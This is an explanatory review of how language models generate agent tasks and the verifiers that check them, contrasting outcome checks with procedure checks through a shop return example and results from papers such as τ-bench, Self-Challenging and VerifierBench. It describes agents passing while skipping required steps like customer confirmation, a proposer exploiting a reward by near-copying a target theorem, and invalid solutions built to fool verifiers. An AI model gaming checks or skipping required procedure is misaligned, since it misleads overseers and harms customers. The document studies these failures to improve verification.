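# Synthetic agent tasks checked by execution: verifying the outcome and verifying the procedure

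## What is a closed loop of task generation, and what can its verifier look at?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps. It sends messages, calls software tools, reads what the tools return and chooses its next action. Companies use agents to write software, operate web browsers and serve customers. To train or test an agent, developers need tasks, a place to attempt them and a way to check whether the agent succeeded. Language models now generate much of this material, including the programs that do the checking. Most of these programs check only the result of the agent's work, and some also check the record of the steps it took.

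### The return desk

Suppose an agent staffs a shop's online help desk. A customer asks to return order 17, worth $40. Under the shop's policy the agent must:

1. authenticate the customer;
2. read the order;
3. state the refund and get an explicit yes;
4. issue one refund to the original card.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built tests of much this kind, in which a second language model plays the customer.

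The shop's database, its tools and the simulated customer make up the *environment*, which the developer can reset before each attempt and inspect afterwards. One attempt is a *run*. The *trace* is the ordered record of a run's messages, tool calls, tool results and intermediate states. The *final state* is the condition of the environment when the run ends, here the contents of the order and payment tables. Researchers also use the terms "rollout", "trajectory" and "episode". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trial" for run, "transcript" for trace and "outcome" for final state. It separates the agent's words from the final state because a booking agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

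A *verifier* returns pass or fail for a run. In reinforcement learning, this verdict becomes a *reward*, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. As the research organisation Epoch AI describes it, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to reinforce the strategies that scored well. The agent therefore becomes more likely to do whatever the verifier passes, whether or not the developer wanted it.

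### Why developers automate the work

Good tasks take skilled labour. According to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, a vendor may build a working clone of PowerPoint for a model to practise in, then hire consultants and designers to write the grading criteria. The same article puts American vendors' data sales to Chinese laboratories alone at roughly half a billion dollars, part of it for environments like this. For the 165 tasks in τ-bench, Yao and colleagues wrote each customer's instructions by hand, ran an agent, read the trace and revised the instructions until they allowed only one final database state. They ran each retail task more than 40 times to find ambiguities.

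Generated tasks are far cheaper. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, point out that τ-bench's successor has only three environments, which they consider far too few for training general agents. Their pipeline produced 1,000 environments and 10,000 tasks, at about $57 per hundred samples. *SCALECUA* (2026) reports a cost of $0.93 to $1.01 per accepted task for tasks in which an agent operates desktop software. But a language model can easily write a task that nobody could complete, so the pipelines check what they generate by running it.

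### Once round the loop

The idea predates language-model agents. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017), one copy of an agent, "Alice", sets a task by carrying it out, and another copy, "Bob", must undo or repeat what Alice did. The rewards favour tasks just beyond Bob's ability. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) adapts this scheme to models that use tools.

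In a current loop, a language model first writes an instruction ("return order 17"), a verifier and usually a reference solution, a worked answer showing that the task can be done. *FACET* (2026), which covers command-line tasks, treats a task as a bundle of instruction, environment, reference solution and verifier, and warns that a mismatch between any of them can spoil the task. For example, an instruction to return order 17 is useless if the generated database has no such order.

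Next the pipeline executes the code. Wang and colleagues run each generated component in isolation and, if it crashes, send the error message back to the model for another try, up to five times. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) requires the reference solution to pass the verifier in a fresh sandbox, which shows that the verifier accepts at least one solution but not that it would reject a bad one.

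In *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), several different agents then try each new task. A successful run is evidence that the task is solvable, the success rate measures its difficulty, and the traces help to check the verifier. But if the generated verifier is too lax, an impossible task can look solvable, so a language model also judges each run using the trace and a list of criteria.

The verdicts can filter runs, so that only passing ones become training examples, or they can serve directly as rewards. These uses are similar when the reward is 0 or 1, because the simplest form of reinforcement learning then amounts to fine-tuning on the runs that passed, as Zhou and colleagues note.

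Finally, the results shape the next tasks. Yang, Ping and colleagues (2026), in *Know What You Don't Know*, write their loop, EvoSyn, as

S_r → D_r → π_(r+1) → F_r → S_(r+1)

where r numbers the rounds. S_r lists the features of a task that the generator can control, together with the effort allotted to each. From it the pipeline produces D_r, a set of tasks with verified successful runs. Training on all the data so far yields the updated agent π_(r+1), and a test on held-out tasks yields the feedback F_r: where the agent is weak, which areas the data has covered, and which failures recur. A language model then either shifts effort among the known features or adds a new one. Failures on refund tasks, for instance, may really come from arithmetic, or from an order of actions that the policy demands, and more refund tasks of the old sort would not help with either. In their experiments the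 average success rate was 70.9% after one round and 77.8% at the end.

Many pipelines omit this last revision and only filter or repair. They still count as closed loops in the broad sense, because the developer uses the results of execution to decide which tasks, verifiers and runs to keep, repair or learn from. In every version, the verifier's mistakes affect which tasks are chosen, the training data and the agent.

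### Outcome verifiers and procedure verifiers

Write s_0 for the starting state, a_t for the agent's action at step t (a tool call or a message), o_t for what comes back, s_t for the state that results, and y for the agent's final answer. The trace of a run with T steps is

τ = (s_0, a_1, o_1, s_1, …, a_T, o_T, s_T, y).

An **outcome verifier** is a function V(s_T, y) that returns 0 or 1 based only on the final state s_T and the final answer y. A **procedure verifier** is a function V(τ) that uses the whole trace τ to check whether the agent respected the required steps, order and limits, and also returns 0 or 1.

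At the return desk, the outcome check tests whether the status of order 17 is "returned" and whether the payment records show a credit of $40. The procedure check tests whether the agent followed the four steps of the policy. Here are five possible runs.

| Run | What the agent does | Outcome check | Procedure check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completes all four steps in order | pass | pass |
| B | Authenticates, reads the order and refunds the card without asking for a yes | pass | fail |
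| C | Does as in A, but sends the $40 to a gift card | pass | fail |
| D | Does as in A, but reads the order twice | pass | pass |
| E | Gets the yes, promises the refund and never issues it | fail | fail |

Run D is a *valid alternative* because it departs from the obvious solution but breaks no rule. Runs B and C are *false passes*, which *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls "corrupt success". A stricter outcome check would catch run C, because the payment table records where the money went. But run B can end with the same database and closing message as run A, and then no function of s_T and y can distinguish the two.

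Cao and colleagues' formal model helps explain why this happens so easily. They divide an agent's actions into reading, writing and communicating, and only writing changes the environment's state. The agent can read order 17 and state the refund without leaving any record in the shop's database. The same may be true of authentication, which often lasts only as long as the session. Their checks run over the full trace instead. One check, "data faithfulness", requires all data the agent communicates to have appeared in an earlier tool result. An agent that told the customer "$40" before opening the order would fail this check, even though the figure is right.

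The reward in Yao and colleagues' benchmark compares the final database with the single expected one and tests whether the agent's messages contain the required information. They acknowledge that an agent could issue a return without explicit confirmation and still score 1, but they defend the reward as fast to compute and already hard enough for the models of 2024. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* checks outcomes for another reason, so that different valid solutions can all receive credit.

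*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a pair of verdicts for each run, (r_outcome, r_process). A run succeeds overall only if both equal 1, and a false pass is a run with r_outcome = 1 and r_process = 0. In the paper's leading example, two agents file identical disputes over an unauthorised bank transaction, but only one gives the customer a notice that American banking rules require in that case.

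Some working verifiers can check parts of the procedure as well as the outcome. The generated verifier in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) takes the starting database, the current one and an optional answer. The starting database is fixed for each task, so these inputs only let it verify the outcome, but its code can also read the history of state changes. *ToolSpace* (2026) combines checks on the final state, required outputs and key intermediate snapshots. The snapshots can show the order in which records changed, but they don't by themselves show what the agent told the customer. Anthropic's sample evaluation for a refund agent tests the final state and also requires certain tool calls, including one to verify identity and one to process the refund. It doesn't specify their order, so as written it would apparently accept an agent that processed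 the refund before verifying identity.

A verifier can receive the trace without checking the procedure. Wang and colleagues give the trace to a *model judge*, a language model acting as verifier, but mainly so that a glitch in the synthetic environment does not cause a wrong verdict on whether the agent completed the task. Their tasks also assume that the customer has already logged in, so step 1 of the return policy never occurs and no verifier could test it.

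A procedure verifier needs a stated procedure, too. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) examines a run in which an airline agent correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings and earned the full outcome reward of 1.0. The paper's tool, AgentPex, found that the agent had combined tool calls with messages to the customer, which the airline's instructions explicitly forbid. It also marked the agent down for not looking up the bookings again after cancelling them, but that requirement came from a plan that a language model had predicted for the task, which is a weaker standard than a written rule.

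### Actions and private reasoning

Many models write out reasoning before they act, and some authors also call that text a "trace". Grading it is a separate problem. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examines whether the reasoning given with a correct answer to a mathematics problem validly derives that answer. If it often doesn't, the text isn't straightforward evidence of how the model reached the answer.

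The reasoning text may not be available anyway. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) distinguishes a model's internal reasoning, the summary that a provider may release, and the output. For the OpenAI models in that study, the provider never releases the raw reasoning, and the summary is often empty.

A procedure verifier can work without any of this. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, and it counts a violation only when an agent makes a tool call that crosses a limit. The call counts even if it returns an error, but merely considering it does not. By the same rule, a return-desk agent complies if it privately considers skipping authentication but then authenticates the customer, and it commits a violation if it refunds the card without asking, however well it reasons about consent.

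### Two ways for a verifier to be wrong

A verifier makes a *false acceptance* when it passes a run that is invalid by its own standard, and a *false rejection* when it fails a valid one. If the outcome check at the return desk tested the order's status but not the amount, it would falsely accept a run that wrongly credited $4. If the procedure check searched the conversation for the word "yes", it would falsely reject a run in which the customer wrote "please go ahead".

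By its own standard, the outcome check makes no error when it passes run B, since the order is returned and the customer has the $40. Run B is a false pass because the check tests too little, and debugging its code would not change that. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a verifier that does make errors inside a loop can reward the same violation repeatedly or keep discarding valid solutions.

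Published error rates need careful reading because papers differ on which class they call "positive". Yin and colleagues treat a valid solution as the positive case, so their true positive rate is the share of valid solutions that the verifier passes, and a false positive is a false acceptance. *Veritas* (2026) follows the same convention. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) plants faults in correct runs at a simulated refund desk and counts how many a judge flags. The faulty run is the positive case, so a false positive is a false rejection, meaning a clean run that the judge flagged.

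A judge's precision and recall can look quite different depending on whether "pass" or "failure" is the positive class. Yu and colleagues compared their model judge with a human expert on 120 traces. They had also used these traces to refine the judge, so the results illustrate the calculation better than they predict accuracy on new cases. The expert passed 27 traces, of which the judge wrongly failed 4, and failed 93, of which the judge wrongly passed 10. With "pass" as the positive class, precision (the share of the judge's passes that the expert also passed) was 69.7% and recall (the share of the expert's passes that the judge also passed) was 85.2%. With "failure" as the positive class, precision was 95.4% and recall was 89.2%. Precision was much lower for passes because the 10 wrong passes were nearly a third of the judge's 33 passes, while the 4 wrong failures were under 5% of its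 87 failures.

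## How does a language model generate a task together with its verifier?

A language model may write a verifier that is faulty, or one that works but checks a different task from the one described in the task's instruction. Pipelines guard against this by making the model also supply something that can be run against the verifier, such as a worked solution or a finished database. Pipelines differ in what they run, and therefore in how much a successful run proves.

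### Solutions that must pass and failures that must not

Zhou and colleagues based their Self-Challenging framework on how people write agent tasks. People try the tools and find out what is possible before they set a goal. In the framework, the same language model explores the environment and writes tasks as the *challenger*, and attempts them as the *executor*.

In τ-bench's retail shop, the challenger receives a customer's ID, looks up the customer's details and orders, and can try out its ideas with the shop's tools. It then submits four things:

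1. an instruction, which tells the simulated customer what to ask for;
2. a verification function, which is code that inspects the final state and answer and returns true or false;
3. an example solution, also in code;
4. three failure cases, which are pieces of code that come close to completing the task but shouldn't pass.

In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants to return a skateboard and be refunded through PayPal. The verification function checks the order's record to see which item the agent returned and which payment method it used. The example failure cases shown to the challenger contain mistakes such as returning the wrong item or using the wrong payment method.

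An automatic checker resets the database and keeps the task only if all the code runs, the example solution passes and every failure case fails. Otherwise it sends the error message back to the challenger, which can revise the task. The executor then attempts the tasks that pass these checks, and the verification function gives each run a reward of 1 or 0.

### Why a 0/1 reward means copying the passing runs

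The main experiments use REINFORCE, the most basic reinforcement-learning algorithm. Write π for the executor, c for a generated task and R_c for its verification function. Training adjusts the executor to reduce

L = −Σ_c E[ R_c(s_T, y) · Σ_t log π(a_t | h_t) ],

where h_t is everything the executor has seen and done before step t, and E averages over the executor's runs. The inner sum is the logarithm of the probability that the executor assigns to the actions in a run. Reducing L therefore makes the actions in rewarded runs more likely.

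If the reward is always 0 or 1, failed runs drop out of the loss, and each passing run contributes −Σ_t log π(a_t | h_t), the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning on that run. The total is therefore the loss for fine-tuning on only the passing runs. The match is exact only for the first update, because after that the executor is no longer the model that produced the stored runs. Zhou and colleagues make six passes over their stored runs, so the match is only approximate for most of their training.

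Under this formula, a good run that the verifier wrongly rejects is lost as training data, but the executor isn't trained to avoid it. The executor learns every action in a passing run, whether or not the action was needed. In the return desk example, run B (the refund without a yes) would carry the same weight as run A.

Both challenger and executor were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. With 800 generated tasks and 12,000 runs, the model's average success on existing test tasks in four environments rose from 12.0% to 23.5%. More than half of that gain came from web browsing, where success rose from 16.2% to 44.9%. Success rose least in the customer-service environments, which have written policies, going from 8.9% to 13.0% in retail and from 2.5% to 4.2% in airline. An earlier method, in which the same model wrote only instructions and then judged the runs, averaged 12.9%.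 That method also skipped the exploration, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the verification code.

The verifier mattered much less when a stronger model supplied the runs. The small model reached 32.2% when trained on all the runs of the larger Llama-3.1-70B, and 27.8% when trained on only the successful ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a much better teacher's failures still contain useful behaviour, such as reasoning about mistakes.

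### What each filter removes

Zhou and colleagues generated retail tasks under increasingly strict filters to see what the solution and the failure cases contribute. One of the researchers then read and labelled 50 runs for each version by hand.

| What the checker requires | Tasks that survive | Main remaining fault |
|---|---|---|
| The verification function runs | 47.7% | Impossible tasks, such as one about an order that doesn't exist |
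| The example solution also passes | 9.5% | Functions that pass unsuccessful runs |
| The three failure cases also fail | 5.2% | Instructions that leave out necessary information |

Requiring a passing solution greatly reduced the number of impossible tasks, but it increased the number of runs that passed without doing what the customer asked. In one task that remained, the customer wanted to exchange a steel water bottle for a glass one. The function checked only that the order's status was "pending (item modified)", so exchanging the wrong item would also have passed. Some functions passed runs in which the agent did nothing.

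Functions that pass any solution were rare at the start, but the filter made them common because it keeps all of them and drops sound functions whenever the challenger's own solution is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of 100 functions pass anything and the other 95 pass only correct solutions. If the challenger's solution is correct one time in ten, the filter keeps all 5 lax functions and about 9.5 of the sound ones, so the lax share rises from 5% to about a third. A weaker challenger raises that share further, because fewer of its sound functions come with a correct solution.

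Failure cases help catch lax verification functions, since a function that passes anything will also pass the cases it should reject. None of the 50 labelled runs for the full method passed wrongly, but with so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be up to about 6%. Three failure cases also test only the mistakes that the challenger thought of. People overlook lax checks too. Zhou and colleagues found that 40% of τ-bench's human-written airline tasks counted as successful if the agent took no action, and they excluded those tasks.

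Many incomplete instructions got through. In one, the customer asked to return a thermostat but had no account details to give, so no agent could have found the order. The example solution still passed, because the challenger had looked up the order number while exploring. The checker runs the function, the solution and the failure cases, but it can't run the instruction. Whether the instruction describes the same task as the code therefore rests on the challenger's word. (The paper calls these runs "false negatives", but they aren't false rejections in the sense used here, since the agent hasn't completed the task.)

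The check also omits the shop's procedure. In the customer-service environments, the example solution is a series of calls that change the database, with no request for the customer's confirmation. No failure case could expose a run that skipped this step, because the function does not receive the conversation as input.

### Generating the shop as well as the task

Agent World Model, a pipeline by Wang and colleagues, generates the environment as well as the tasks. GPT-5 starts from 100 popular domain names and writes scenarios, such as an online shop, with ten tasks for each. Using the tasks as requirements, the model designs a database with the tables they need, fills it with sample records, specifies a set of tools and writes their code. The average environment has 35 tools and nearly 2,000 lines of code. The model also writes a verification module for each task, which compares the database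 before and after a run and extracts the relevant changes. For the return of order 17, the module might report that the order's status changed to "returned" and that a $40 credit appeared.

The pipeline fed error messages back for repair, and 87% to 88% of the databases, sample data and tool code ran successfully, after 1.1 tries on average. But two model judges, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, reviewed 100 of the environments and found bugs in 74% and 83% of them, respectively. They judged that the bugs blocked 14.0% and 11.5% of the tasks. No stage of the pipeline produces a worked solution, so nothing shows at the outset that a given task can be done.

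Because of these imperfections, Wang and colleagues use GPT-5 to give the final verdict, based on both the verification module's findings and the trace. The verdict is "completed" (reward 1), "partially completed" (0.1), "agent error" (0) or "environment error" (0). They compared this method with two simpler verifiers by training agents with each. The table shows success rates on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, for two sizes of the Qwen3 model.

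| Verifier used in training | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 26.4% | 36.7% |
| Model judge only | 26.4% | 31.0% |
| Code only | 29.6% | 29.5% |
| Code and judge | 33.5% | 39.0% |

Training on both verifiers together gave the best results at both model sizes, while training on either one alone left the larger model worse than no training. This is indirect evidence about the verifiers, because it measures how well the trained agents perform rather than whether the verdicts are correct. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 judge 100 runs five times each, and its verdict flipped on 9.2% of them. This shows how consistent the judge is, but it could still make the same mistake all five times.

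In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026), a coding agent cloned 149 real websites, and a language model wrote about 50 tasks for each clone along with programs that carry them out. In one task, a web agent must sort the apartments in Columbus, Ohio by price and name the cheapest. The program gets the name from the clone's database, and the verifier checks the agent's answer against that name. Four graduate students examined a sample of about 30 tasks by hand and found that 90% could be done as described, but only 76% of the verifiers judged completion correctly.

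The most common fault came from resetting the clone, which could change its random sample data while the verifier still checked for the old answer. The program had identified the cheapest apartment only in the data present when it ran. Chae and colleagues could fix these errors by running the programs again. Yin and colleagues' VerifierBench evaluates generated verifiers on a larger scale, and other pipelines add panels of model judges to review tasks before accepting them.

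### A target state that an agent has already reached

*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu et al., 2026) uses three agents with different roles to produce the environment, the starting state and the target state. It avoids writing a separate verification function for each task.

The *Architect* expands a short description of a business into a written policy. It then translates the policy into database tables and *triggers*, which are rules that the database applies whenever someone tries to change a record. If a change would break a rule, the trigger blocks it and returns a policy-violation error. Other triggers make follow-up changes that the policy requires, such as reducing the stock after a sale.

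The *Set Designer* fills the database with records close to the policy's limits. For instance, if a class holds at most N people, it starts with N − 1 already booked. A task then can't easily avoid the rule, because one more booking fills the class and the next must fail.

The *Explorer* consists of two models, one playing a client with a goal and the other a consultant that has the policy and operates the tools. They work through the client's requests, encounter the triggers and look for alternatives. When they finish, the pipeline saves the database as the target state. It then rewrites their conversation as a task description that gives the client's goals but omits the tool calls and internal identifiers.

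To check a later run, the verifier counts the database rows that differ:

DIFF(s, s*) = Σ_T |rows(T, s) △ rows(T, s*)|,

where s is the state to be checked, s* is the target state, T ranges over the tables, and △ picks out the rows that occur in one state but not the other. The comparison ignores technical details such as timestamps and automatically numbered IDs. A run passes only if DIFF is 0 at the end.

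In the return desk example, suppose the target marks order 17 as returned and contains a new row for the $40 credit to the card. DIFF starts at 3 because the old and new versions of the order row count as two differences and the missing credit row counts as one. Issuing the credit reduces DIFF to 2, and then marking the order as returned reduces it to 0. Run B reaches 0 and passes. Run C ends at 2 because it has a gift-card row where the target has a card row.

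For reinforcement learning, Zeng and colleagues also reward each step for how much of the original difference it removes and subtract a penalty when a trigger blocks an action. This adds a limited check on the procedure. A trigger could stop run C when the agent tries to pay the wrong account. It could stop run B only if the environment recorded the customer's yes in the database, which an ordinary database wouldn't do unless the shop set it up that way.

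Execution proves more here than in the previous pipeline. Two models have reached the target state without breaking any trigger, so it is reachable. But a model checks whether the triggers match the written policy, so a rule that both the Architect and this checker misread would go unenforced. The rewritten description must also allow only the saved state as a result, or the verifier will reject a valid alternative. Zeng and colleagues call their check "path-independent", which is useful when several routes are acceptable but a drawback when the policy forbids one of them.

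The pipeline produced 20,000 tasks. Training raised Qwen3-32B's success rate on τ²-bench from 40.7% to 79.5%. Fine-tuning alone, on successful runs by the stronger model DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, reached 77.5%, so most of the gain didn't need reinforcement learning. The result suggests that the tasks and the filter are good, but much of the skill came from the stronger model.

### Self-play with an executor or a proof checker as referee

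In proposer-solver self-play, the model that writes the tasks also learns from the results. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Questioning Language Models* that when the proposer and the solver start as the same model, as they usually do, there is no reason to trust the proposer's solution over the solver's. This makes a reliable verifier more important. For arithmetic and algebra, they reward the solver for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, which works only where the majority is usually right.

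Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use a Python interpreter as referee. Each task consists of a program p, an input i and an output o, with o = p(i). To create one, the model proposes a program and an input. The interpreter rejects it if the code has errors, uses unsafe operations or gives varying results, and otherwise runs it to obtain the output. The solver must then supply whichever part the pipeline hides:

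- the output, given the program and the input;
- an input that would produce the given output;
- the program, given examples of its inputs and outputs and a short description written by the proposer.

The interpreter checks the answer. When the solver must find an input, any input that produces the right output can pass. The training used no outside example tasks and raised average mathematics scores by 10.9 points for a general seven-billion-parameter model and by 15.2 points for a coding model of the same size.

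The interpreter is so reliable a verifier because the task is mostly the code itself. A solver asked for an output or an input gets no English instruction that could conflict with the verifier. A solver asked for the program gets a description from the proposer that could be wrong, but it also has examples to work from. An interpreter can't check "return order 17" as reliably, because someone has to decide what the sentence requires and translate that into code.

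*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) replaces test runs with mathematical proof. The proposer writes a formal specification, a precise statement of which inputs a program must accept and what must be true of its output. The solver writes a program in Rust together with the material for a proof, and a tool called Verus checks them. Verus is *sound*, meaning that any program it accepts meets the specification on every permitted input. It isn't *complete*, so it may reject a correct program whose proof it can't verify. Wilf and colleagues chose to fine-tune on passing solutions partly because of these false rejections, since that method ignores rejected programs instead of penalising them.

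Training on every solution, whether or not Verus accepted it, lowered the average score across the tests from 43.3% to 27.9%. Verus also checks that a specification is well formed, and only 47.7% of the distinct specifications were. It can't check whether a specification expresses what anyone wanted. For example, if a specification for a sorting program required only that the output be sorted, a program that always returned an empty list would provably satisfy it.

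*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) brings self-play back to agents that act in an environment. Its proposer first explores, then declares a task and carries it out. While doing the task, the proposer can mark subtasks as complete, and the pipeline saves the state each time, much as ToolSpace saves key snapshots. The final state becomes the verification target. A solver that doesn't complete the task still earns credit for the share of saved subtask states it reached, in any order.

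On AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web applications, a model with 30 billion parameters completed 59.7% of the test tasks after this training. The figure was 51.9% with Self-Challenging and 62.7% after reinforcement learning on tasks written by people. When the proposer wrote tasks without acting them out, and the solvers' most common final state served as the target, the score was 29.5%. Having the proposer act out the tasks raised it to 45.8%, and adding the subtasks raised it to 59.7%.

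Liu and colleagues' method proves that the saved states are reachable, but the proposer describes them in its own words and may do so inaccurately. A rule-based filter only requires every application or object in the description to appear somewhere in the proposer's run. On AppWorld, the final check compares only the applications that the proposer changed and that the task mentions, so a solver that did damage in another application would still pass. According to the paper's ethics statement, these checks measure completion, not whether a task is safe or appropriate.

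### Setting difficulty from success rates

Many of these systems estimate a task's difficulty by letting the solver try it several times. If p is the chance that one run succeeds, the estimate p̂ is the share of runs that pass. Tasks at either extreme are of little use for training. A common algorithm, GRPO, compares runs at the same task with one another and learns from the differences in their rewards. With G runs and a 0/1 reward, all the rewards are equal with probability

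p^G + (1 − p)^G,

and then the group gives no signal. For G = 8, this happens less than 1% of the time if p = 0.5, but about 66% of the time if p = 0.05. Liu and colleagues introduced partial credit to recover some signal from groups in which every run fails.

Systems differ in which of the remaining tasks they favour. Zhao and colleagues reward the proposer with 1 − p̂, where p̂ is the fraction of runs that pass, or with 0 if every run passes or every run fails. *More* (2026) uses the same rule with eight runs. Liu and colleagues use 1 − |2p̂ − 1|, which is highest when half the runs pass, and add bonuses for subtasks and varied actions. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) filters tasks before the solver trains on them and keeps any task that some runs pass and others fail.

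| Successes in 8 runs | Reward in Zhao and colleagues and *More* | Difficulty reward in Liu and colleagues | Filter in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | drop |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 | keep |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | keep |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 | keep |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | drop |

Wilf and colleagues prompt their proposer without training it. They show it earlier problems labelled by difficulty (easy at a pass rate of 0.8 or above, hard below 0.2, impossible at 0) and ask for new ones at a chosen level. This gave them only partial control over difficulty, since the solver passed 55% of the time on problems meant to be easy, 45% on medium ones and 36% on hard ones. Removing the labels lowered the average score by 5.6%, and always showing the proposer the same examples lowered it by 10.6%, so variety seems to have mattered more than difficulty.

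*CompassPlay* (2026) gives a further reason for doubt: a solver can learn very different things from two tasks with the same success rate. Its method rewards the proposer for a task if training on it would move the solver's parameters in the same direction as training on a set of reference problems. In a test based on Zhao and colleagues' system, the model averaged 46.6% on coding before training. It reached 55.0% when only the solver learned, 56.9% with the difficulty reward for the proposer and 58.4% with the new reward. On mathematics, the difficulty reward didn't help (47.7%, against 48.0% without it), while the model reached 50.4% with the new reward. The solver-only figures come from a single run, so small differences mean little, but most of the improvement evidently didn't depend on rewarding the proposer for difficulty.

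The new reward could also be exploited. In a second experiment, on proving theorems, the proposer was given the theorem whose proof set the desired direction. By the 75th round, 96% of its eligible proposals were near-copies of that theorem, all with proofs that the checker accepted. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying.

Verifier errors also distort the success rate. An impossible task whose verifier passes one run in eight by accident scores 0.875 under Zhao and colleagues' rule, more than a sound task of medium difficulty. Failures are ambiguous too. In Wang and colleagues' training, 24% to 28% of the tasks were never solved, depending on the model. They take this as evidence that the tasks are hard, but a task blocked by a bug would also never be solved, and their own review found that 11.5% to 14% of tasks were blocked.

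If the verifier checks only the outcome, the success rate measures only how hard the outcome is to reach. Suppose a return-desk agent breaks the policy in all eight runs by refunding the card without asking. All eight runs pass, so the task looks trivial, and a filter that keeps only tasks with mixed results drops it. The training set would therefore lose tasks whose only difficulty is following the procedure, and the agent would get no practice at the step it keeps skipping.

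## How reliable are the verifiers that language models write?

Papers on task generation mostly judge their verifiers indirectly, by how well agents perform after training. In VerifierBench, a benchmark from October 2026, Yin and colleagues test the verdicts directly. An agent gets a task's instruction and environment, as if it had to do the task, but writes a verifier instead. They then run the verifier on solutions the agent hasn't seen and compare its verdicts with the correct ones.

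### How VerifierBench scores a verifier

The 222 tasks come from six existing benchmarks. In 95 *tool-call tasks*, the verifier checks which functions an agent called and with what arguments. In 80 *state tasks*, which include customer-service tasks like the return desk, it checks the record of an agent's interactions or the state they produced. In 47 *code tasks*, it checks a proposed change to a software project.

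Each task has about 22 hidden test cases, which makes 4,993 in all:

- 222 reference solutions;
- 1,344 valid alternatives, of which 840 differ only in presentation and 504 use another implementation or route;
- 2,629 ordinary errors, such as unfinished work or a wrong value;
- 798 attacks, which are invalid solutions built to fool a verifier.

Yin and colleagues classify only two of these cases as process violations, so the benchmark provides very little evidence about whether models can write good procedure verifiers.

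For each task, they calculate the share of valid solutions that the verifier passes and the share of invalid solutions that it fails. Averaging each share over all tasks gives the true positive rate (TPR) and the true negative rate (TNR), in percent. The overall score is the *normalised balanced accuracy*:

BA_norm = TPR + TNR − 100.

Claude Opus 4.8, for example, has a TPR of 67.7 and a TNR of 86.3, so it scores 54.0. Perfect verifiers would score 100, and a verifier that either passes everything or fails everything would score 0. Crashes and timeouts earn no credit, so a score can fall below 0.

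### Valid solutions are the harder half

All 19 models wrote their verifiers in the same *harness*, the software that runs a model as an agent and gives it tools.

| Model | Score | Valid solutions passed | Invalid solutions failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.1 | 67.4% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.0 | 67.7% | 86.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 53.4 | 70.2% | 83.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.9 | 56.8% | 96.0% |
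| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.9 | 56.5% | 96.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 48.8 | 68.1% | 80.8% |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 46.8 | 57.0% | 89.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.6 | 61.6% | 85.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.8 | 65.5% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 40.5 | 60.7% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 40.2 | 57.6% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 35.7 | 52.4% | 83.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.2 | 52.5% | 82.7% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Code | 29.7 | 45.0% | 84.8% |
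| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 26.8 | 41.1% | 85.7% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 22.8 | 27.4% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 22.2 | 35.2% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2 | 31.7% | 82.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 10.6 | 21.1% | 89.5% |

The list leaves out Claude Opus 5 and every model released since October 2026, so the best current models may do better. Each model wrote only one set of verifiers, which makes small differences in rank unreliable.

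Every model's verifiers were worse at passing valid solutions (21.1% to 70.2%) than at failing invalid ones (79.2% to 96.3%). Crashes don't explain the gap, because every model's verifiers explicitly failed at least 57% of the valid solutions they didn't pass.

Scores also depended on the harness. Claude Opus 4.8 rose to 66.2 in Anthropic's Claude Code, the highest score among all 36 combinations of model and harness. But OpenAI's Codex lowered the scores of all four GPT models tested in it, by 4.1 to 26.6 points.

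The gap also depends heavily on the type of task:

| Task type | Valid solutions passed (mean) | Invalid solutions failed (mean) | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call | 79.2% | 85.8% | 85.2 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| State | 27.7% | 85.2% | 34.6 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Code | 40.2% | 90.6% | 76.9 (Kimi K3) |

On tool-call tasks, there is little or no gap between results on valid and invalid solutions, and eight of the models did better on valid ones. On state tasks, the type that pipelines need for simulated shops, banks and airlines, no model's verifiers passed even half of the valid solutions.

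### Verifiers that reject everything

Most of the false rejections come from verifiers that reject every solution to their task, right or wrong. In detailed records for nine of the models, these verifiers produced 87.9% to 96.0% of all false rejections.

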